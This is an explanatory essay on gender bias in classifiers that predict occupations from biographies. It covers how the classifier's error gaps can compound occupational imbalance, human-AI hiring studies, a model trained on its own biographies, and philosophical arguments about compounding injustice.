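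Steed and colleagues balanced the training data by discarding biographies of the majority gender until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, but the gaps barely changed (a correlation of 0.94). This result doesn't fit well with the idea that the classifier merely learns that surgeons are usually men, because half the surgeons in the balanced data are women. It fits better with the idea that the biographies of female and male surgeons differ in content, whether because women and men describe themselves differently or because they specialise in different areas. Steed and colleagues point out that resampling does not change the context in which words appear. Pre-training may also contribute, because a pre-trained model can already have associations between gender and work that balanced biographies do not erase.

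Removing the indicators can also widen a gap. Jourdan and colleagues renamed everyone Camille and gave everyone the same gender's pronouns in the texts they gave to DistilBERT. They replaced the words instead of deleting them because the model is sensitive to sentence structure. Men's advantage among surgeons narrowed, but women's among physicians grew, partly because the model now assigned more women to both occupations. Precision (how often a label is right) showed the opposite pattern, with men's advantage growing among surgeons and women's shrinking among physicians. When a model labels more women as surgeons, it correctly identifies more female surgeons but also mislabels more women in other occupations.

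### When deletion seems to be enough

An experiment from 2025 appears to contradict these findings. Researchers deleted pronouns and gendered titles from a set of texts, then used them to train a simple classifier, on top of a small language model, to tell nurses from professors. Gender matched occupation perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could have relied on gender alone. When tested on data in which gender and occupation were unrelated, it was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% accurate for the combination of gender and occupation it classified worst. A similar classifier trained with the gendered words was only 63% accurate overall. With the words deleted, accuracy was 86.5% when the classifier used a later layer of the language model.

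Distinguishing nurses from professors is much easier than the original task of choosing among 28 occupations. Nurses and professors do different work and their biographies share little vocabulary, so few biographies are ambiguous enough for a word like *mother* to change the prediction. In the original task, the classifier also has to separate surgeons from physicians and physicians from nurses, where weak clues about gender can determine which occupation it predicts.

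The measures differ too. The experiment shows that the classifier no longer fails badly for any group, but not that it serves women and men equally. The worst-served group had a rate of 89.2%, and if the four groups were the same size, the other three averaged 95.2%. The other gender in that group's occupation could then have had any rate from 89.2% to 100%, so the gender gap could have been anywhere from zero to almost 11 percentage points.

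## Would such a classifier make an occupation's imbalance worse?

If a recruiter used the bag-of-words classifier to find surgeons, women would make up a smaller share of the surgeons it found than of all surgeons in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this compounding the imbalance, and prove that it happens whenever the minority gender in an occupation has the lower true positive rate. Whether the occupation itself would become more unequal depends on how recruiters use the results and on who enters and leaves it.

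### The theorem

Let $\pi_g$ be the share of an occupation's members who belong to gender $g$, and let $h$ stand for the other gender. If $\pi_g < 0.5$ and $\mathrm{TPR}_g < \mathrm{TPR}_h$, then

$$P[G = g \mid Y = \hat{Y} = y] < \pi_g.$$

The left-hand side is gender $g$'s share of the true positives, the people in the occupation whom the classifier recognises. To prove the theorem, note that a fraction $\pi_g\,\mathrm{TPR}_g$ of the occupation consists of people of gender $g$ whom the classifier recognises, and a fraction $\pi_h\,\mathrm{TPR}_h$ consists of people of gender $h$ whom it recognises. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of gender $g$ among the true positives:

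$$\frac{P[G = g \mid Y = \hat{Y} = y]}{P[G = h \mid Y = \hat{Y} = y]} = \frac{\pi_g}{\pi_h} \times \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_g}{\mathrm{TPR}_h}.$$

The last fraction is below 1, so the odds, and therefore the share, are lower than in the occupation as a whole.

Among 10,000 surgeons with the same make-up as the test data, 1,460 would be women and 8,540 men. The classifier correctly labels 54.5% of the women and 71% of the men, or about 796 and 6,063 people. Women therefore make up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly labels, compared with 14.6% of all the surgeons. The ratio of women to men is multiplied by 0.545/0.71, or about 0.77.

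The proof does not require gender $g$ to be in the minority, so any group with the lower rate loses share. If women were 80% of an occupation and the classifier recognised 60% of them and 80% of the men, women's share would fall to 75%, and the imbalance would shrink. The correlation between the gaps and women's share means that the loss usually falls on the minority. In the exceptions that Chen and colleagues found, such as filmmakers and pastors, the classifier would reduce the imbalance.

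The theorem also leaves out false positives. A recruiter who searches for surgeons gets everyone the classifier labels as a surgeon, including people who are not surgeons. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 12 women and 88 men as surgeons and wrongly adds 20 other people. If 10 of those 20 are women, women make up 18% of the shortlist, more than their share of surgeons. If only one is a woman, women make up 11%.

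Orgad and Belinkov's precision results for RoBERTa suggest that false positives often raise women's share of the people classified into mostly male occupations. A shortlist of surgeons, for example, can therefore look more balanced than it would if it included only the real surgeons. This does not help the female surgeons whom the classifier missed, and a recruiter who reads the biographies will probably remove the people who aren't surgeons.

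### Ten rounds of selection

De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people had to pass such a classifier again and again. In each of ten rounds, the true positives became the entire pool of candidates for the next round. The researchers fitted a straight line to the neural network's gaps, so that the gap in each round depended on the gender's current share:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_g^{(t)} = \beta_1 \pi_g^{(t)} + \beta_0.$$

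The share in the next round is then

$$\pi_g^{(t+1)} = \frac{\pi_g^{(t)}\,\mathrm{TPR}_g^{(t)}}{\pi_g^{(t)}\,\mathrm{TPR}_g^{(t)} + \pi_h^{(t)}\left(\mathrm{TPR}_g^{(t)} - \mathrm{Gap}_g^{(t)}\right)}.$$

The preprint has a plus sign before the gap in this formula, but it should be a minus under the paper's definition of the gap. With a plus, women's share of surgeons would rise to 19.7% after one round. The researchers report that the imbalances grew, so the plus sign is probably a misprint and not a mistake in the simulation.

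A simpler version keeps the true positive rates for female and male surgeons fixed. Women's share of surgeons then falls from 14.6% to 11.6%, 9.2% and 7.2% in the first three rounds, and to 1.2% after ten. In the researchers' version, the gap between the rates changes with the share, so a minority's disadvantage grows as its share shrinks.

These falls depend on strong assumptions, including that nobody new enters the occupation. With fixed rates, only about 281 of the 10,000 surgeons would remain after ten rounds, three of them women. If half of every pool were new surgeons, of whom 14.6% were women, women's share of the pool would level off at about 12%.

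The simulation also assumes that the classifier makes new mistakes in each round. But a classifier gives the same biography the same answer every time, so anyone who passed once would pass again, and women's share would stay at 11.6% after the first round. It could fall further only if the classifier or the biographies changed.

The gap also might not widen as women's share of an occupation fell. The fitted line is based on data from different occupations at one time, not from any occupation as it changed. Steed and colleagues' experiment with balanced training data also suggests that the gaps depend on more than gender shares.

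Finally, a surgeon whom a classifier overlooks may miss a vacancy, but she leaves the pool only if this drives her out of the profession. Employers also find candidates in other ways. If half of the candidates came through channels that reflected the profession's make-up, women would be 13.1% of the candidates after one round, rather than 11.6%.

Later stages of recruiting can also reverse the loss, although De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that unfairness persists when classifiers are used in sequence. They contrast this with a result by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento that two fair classifiers may be unfair in sequence. By the odds formula, if two stages make independent mistakes and each multiplies women's odds by 0.77, together they multiply them by 0.59. But a later stage that multiplied the odds by 1.30 would cancel the effect of the first. A recruiter who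 reviews the classifier's suggestions could cancel the loss in this way or make it worse.

### People who see a classifier's suggestions

In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) collected 38,400 judgements from workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw eight biographies and had to pick the four people in a target occupation, such as surgeon. The other four came from an occupation that classifiers often confuse with it, such as physician. Half the people from each occupation were women. The researchers masked names, but pronouns are visible in their published example.

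Some workers had no help. Others saw picks from a bag-of-words classifier, from a neural network simpler than the one in the 2019 study, or from a program that chose at random. The table gives the results for surgeons.

| Who chose | Surgeons correctly picked | Gender gap | Significant at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61% | −0.06 | No |
| Bag-of-words alone | 82% | −0.16 | Yes |
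| People with bag-of-words advice | 74% | −0.16 | Yes |
| Neural network alone | 89% | −0.07 | Yes |
| People with neural-network advice | 68% | −0.03 | No |
| People with random advice | 61% | −0.13 | Yes |

With bag-of-words advice, people picked about 66% of the female surgeons and 82% of the male ones, up from 58% and 64% without help, so the gain was larger for male surgeons. At these rates, if 14.6% of surgeons were women, women would make up 13.4% of the surgeons people picked without help and 12.1% of those they picked with bag-of-words advice. With the neural network's advice, the figure would be 14.1%.

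These results don't show that people copied the bag-of-words classifier's bias. Random advice produced almost as large a gap, although it contained no information about who was a surgeon. Peng and colleagues also tested whether each gap differed from zero, not whether it differed from the gap without advice. Each row covers about 400 women and 400 men, so by a rough calculation the difference between −0.06 and −0.16 is only about two standard errors.

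The paper's text describes the neural network as having no significant bias in any occupation, but its table of results marks significant gaps for surgeons (−0.07), physicians (0.09) and paralegals (0.11). People who saw the network's advice had no significant gap in any of the six occupations tested, so they did better than the network in this respect.

One reason may be that the workers followed the neural network's suggestions less often. When the bag-of-words classifier was wrong, they accepted its suggestion 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the occupation, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a bag-of-words model easier to understand. They did not test this, and the workers saw only the suggestions, not how either classifier had reached them.

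### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Crowdworkers guessing occupations are a poor substitute for recruiters filling vacancies. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. When a recruiter starts on a vacancy, the portal's software recommends 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can look through these or go straight to a manual search. Names, photographs and gender are hidden. The data cover 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025.

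The study's measure is the rate at which women in the database were selected, divided by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Multiplying the number of women per man in the pool by this ratio gives the number of women per man in the selection, as with the ratio of true positive rates in the theorem. If half the pool were women, a ratio of 0.7 would make the selection 41% women.

Recruiters who skipped the recommendations contacted women at 0.813 times the rate at which they contacted men. If Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top picks, the ratio would have been 0.699. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates had the highest ratio, 0.854.

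Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produce the fairest lists. But the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies where they used them may differ from the rest. A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable. Where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the software's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 and the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854, so the recruiters offset about half of the software's shortfall from equality.

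These overall ratios do not account for qualifications. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower them even if recruiters treated equally qualified women and men alike. Kaya and Bogers therefore also compared women and men whose CVs belonged to the same job category. In nine of the ten categories with the largest share of men, recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men. The exception was executive management, with a ratio of 1.39. Among electricians, women had about 19% of the CVs and the ratio was 0.59, which implies that they received about 12% of the contacts.

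Of the ten categories with the largest share of women, men had the lower rate in five, including hairdressing and medical secretarial work, and women in the other five, including nursing (0.87) and childcare (0.73). The minority gender therefore lost share in 14 of the 20 categories overall. This resembles the 2019 pattern, though women were at a disadvantage more often than it would predict. The category figures describe whom recruiters contacted, with or without recommendations, so they do not isolate the software's effect.

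Jobindex does not know which candidates employers hired, and it did not retrain the software during the study. The data therefore cannot show whether the recommendations changed the make-up of any occupation, or whether the software's choices became part of its training data.

### A model trained on its own biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a different kind of loop, in which a language model learns from text it has written. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 27,752 real biographies, with an equal number from each occupation. The model then wrote new biographies, which served as training data for the next round.

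The researchers compared two regimes. In the recursive regime, each round continued training the previous round's model. In the iterative regime, each round trained a fresh copy on newly written biographies, so only the texts carried over. The model wrote the texts either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real biography or by imitating three examples. After each round, the researchers gave it real biographies and asked it to choose between the correct occupation and one alternative, such as nurse or physician. The table gives the RMS gap in percentage points.

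| Training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, continued texts | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Recursive, imitated examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Iterative, continued texts | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Iterative, imitated examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Real biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

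The gap grew in three of the four experiments with synthetic text and stayed roughly level with real biographies, so repeated training alone does not explain the growth. In the recursive experiment with imitated examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting level. By then, the model's accuracy on the occupation task had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen to about the level of guessing. The gap may therefore have narrowed more because the model got worse overall than because it became fairer.

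Proskurina and colleagues say that the training amplified existing associations between gender and occupation. This fits nurses better than surgeons. In the recursive experiment with continued texts, women's advantage among nurses grew from 9 to 43 percentage points, but men's 4-point advantage among surgeons disappeared. Unlike the 2019 simulation, the experiment removes nobody from a pool of candidates. It shows that a model's gaps can grow when it learns from its own output, but not that an occupation becomes less balanced.

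### When is a compounded imbalance unjust?

A growing imbalance is not necessarily unjust. De-Arteaga and colleagues connect imbalance to injustice through a principle that the legal scholar Deborah Hellman sets out in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017). Hellman draws on a 1969 US court ruling against a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The court objected that the system carried past discrimination into the present.

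According to Hellman, someone compounds an injustice when they add to the harm it did to a victim and treat the injustice, or its effects, as a reason to do so. A life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner abused her does both. A shopkeeper who opens next to a rival weakened by a robbery may add to the harm, but compounds the injustice only if the robbery or its effects are a reason for opening there.

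De-Arteaga and colleagues apply the principle only if past discrimination caused the gender imbalance. Their data cannot show why few surgeons are women or why few dietitians are men. Hellman argues in a later paper, *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), that decision-makers need only act on the best available evidence, and that their reason to hold back grows stronger as it becomes more likely that injustice caused the correlation. Other considerations can outweigh this reason, and in hiring it may matter only when candidates have similar qualifications.

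The principle applies fairly well to a classifier that reads pronouns. If discrimination kept women out of surgery, the classifier uses an effect of that injustice, the low share of women among surgeons, as evidence that a particular woman is not a surgeon. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms* (Hellman), an article on US constitutional law, proposes that courts presumptively forbid the state to use sex as a predictor when its predictive power probably results from past injustice. Hellman's 2020 paper extends the moral principle to other traits that correlate with sex because of injustice, which could include some of the words left after scrubbing.

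A misclassified surgeon is less clearly a victim of the earlier injustice. She did become a surgeon, and the discrimination that made women rare in her profession may have harmed only other women. The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson raises a similar problem in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021). He imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa whom a decision-maker rejects because of a generalisation about Black candidates. The decision seems just as troubling, although it adds nothing to any injustice she has suffered.

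Eidelson's main objection is that past injustice need not be part of the decision-maker's reasons. An employer who wants a skilled worker would want the same skills in a world without injustice. If a candidate lacks them because of past wrongs, the employer still rejects her only because she lacks the skills. A recruiter looking for surgeons could say the same about evidence of surgical experience.

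Hellman considers such a case in her 2020 paper, in which an employer rejects a woman whose underfunded school left her with poor skills. Hellman holds that the employer still bears some responsibility, because it chose its criteria knowing that unjust schooling affects who can meet them. In a published reply to Eidelson, she kept this view and suggested that their intuitions may differ. The objection also has less force against an occupation classifier than against a test of skills. The misclassified surgeon already has the job the recruiter is searching for, so the classifier fails by the recruiter's own standard.

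Eidelson prefers an argument about the future effects of selection. When status and opportunity follow gender or race, people form stereotypes and adjust their ambitions to fit them, which helps keep the pattern in place. He therefore objects to selection that reproduces the pattern, even if each decision is accurate. Prediction makes this worse, he argues, because the strongest members of a disadvantaged group tend to have less in common with other strong candidates, so their success is harder to predict. The surgeons whom the classifier misses are a plausible example. The argument holds only if the classifier helps keep women rare in surgery, but nobody has to establish why they are rare.
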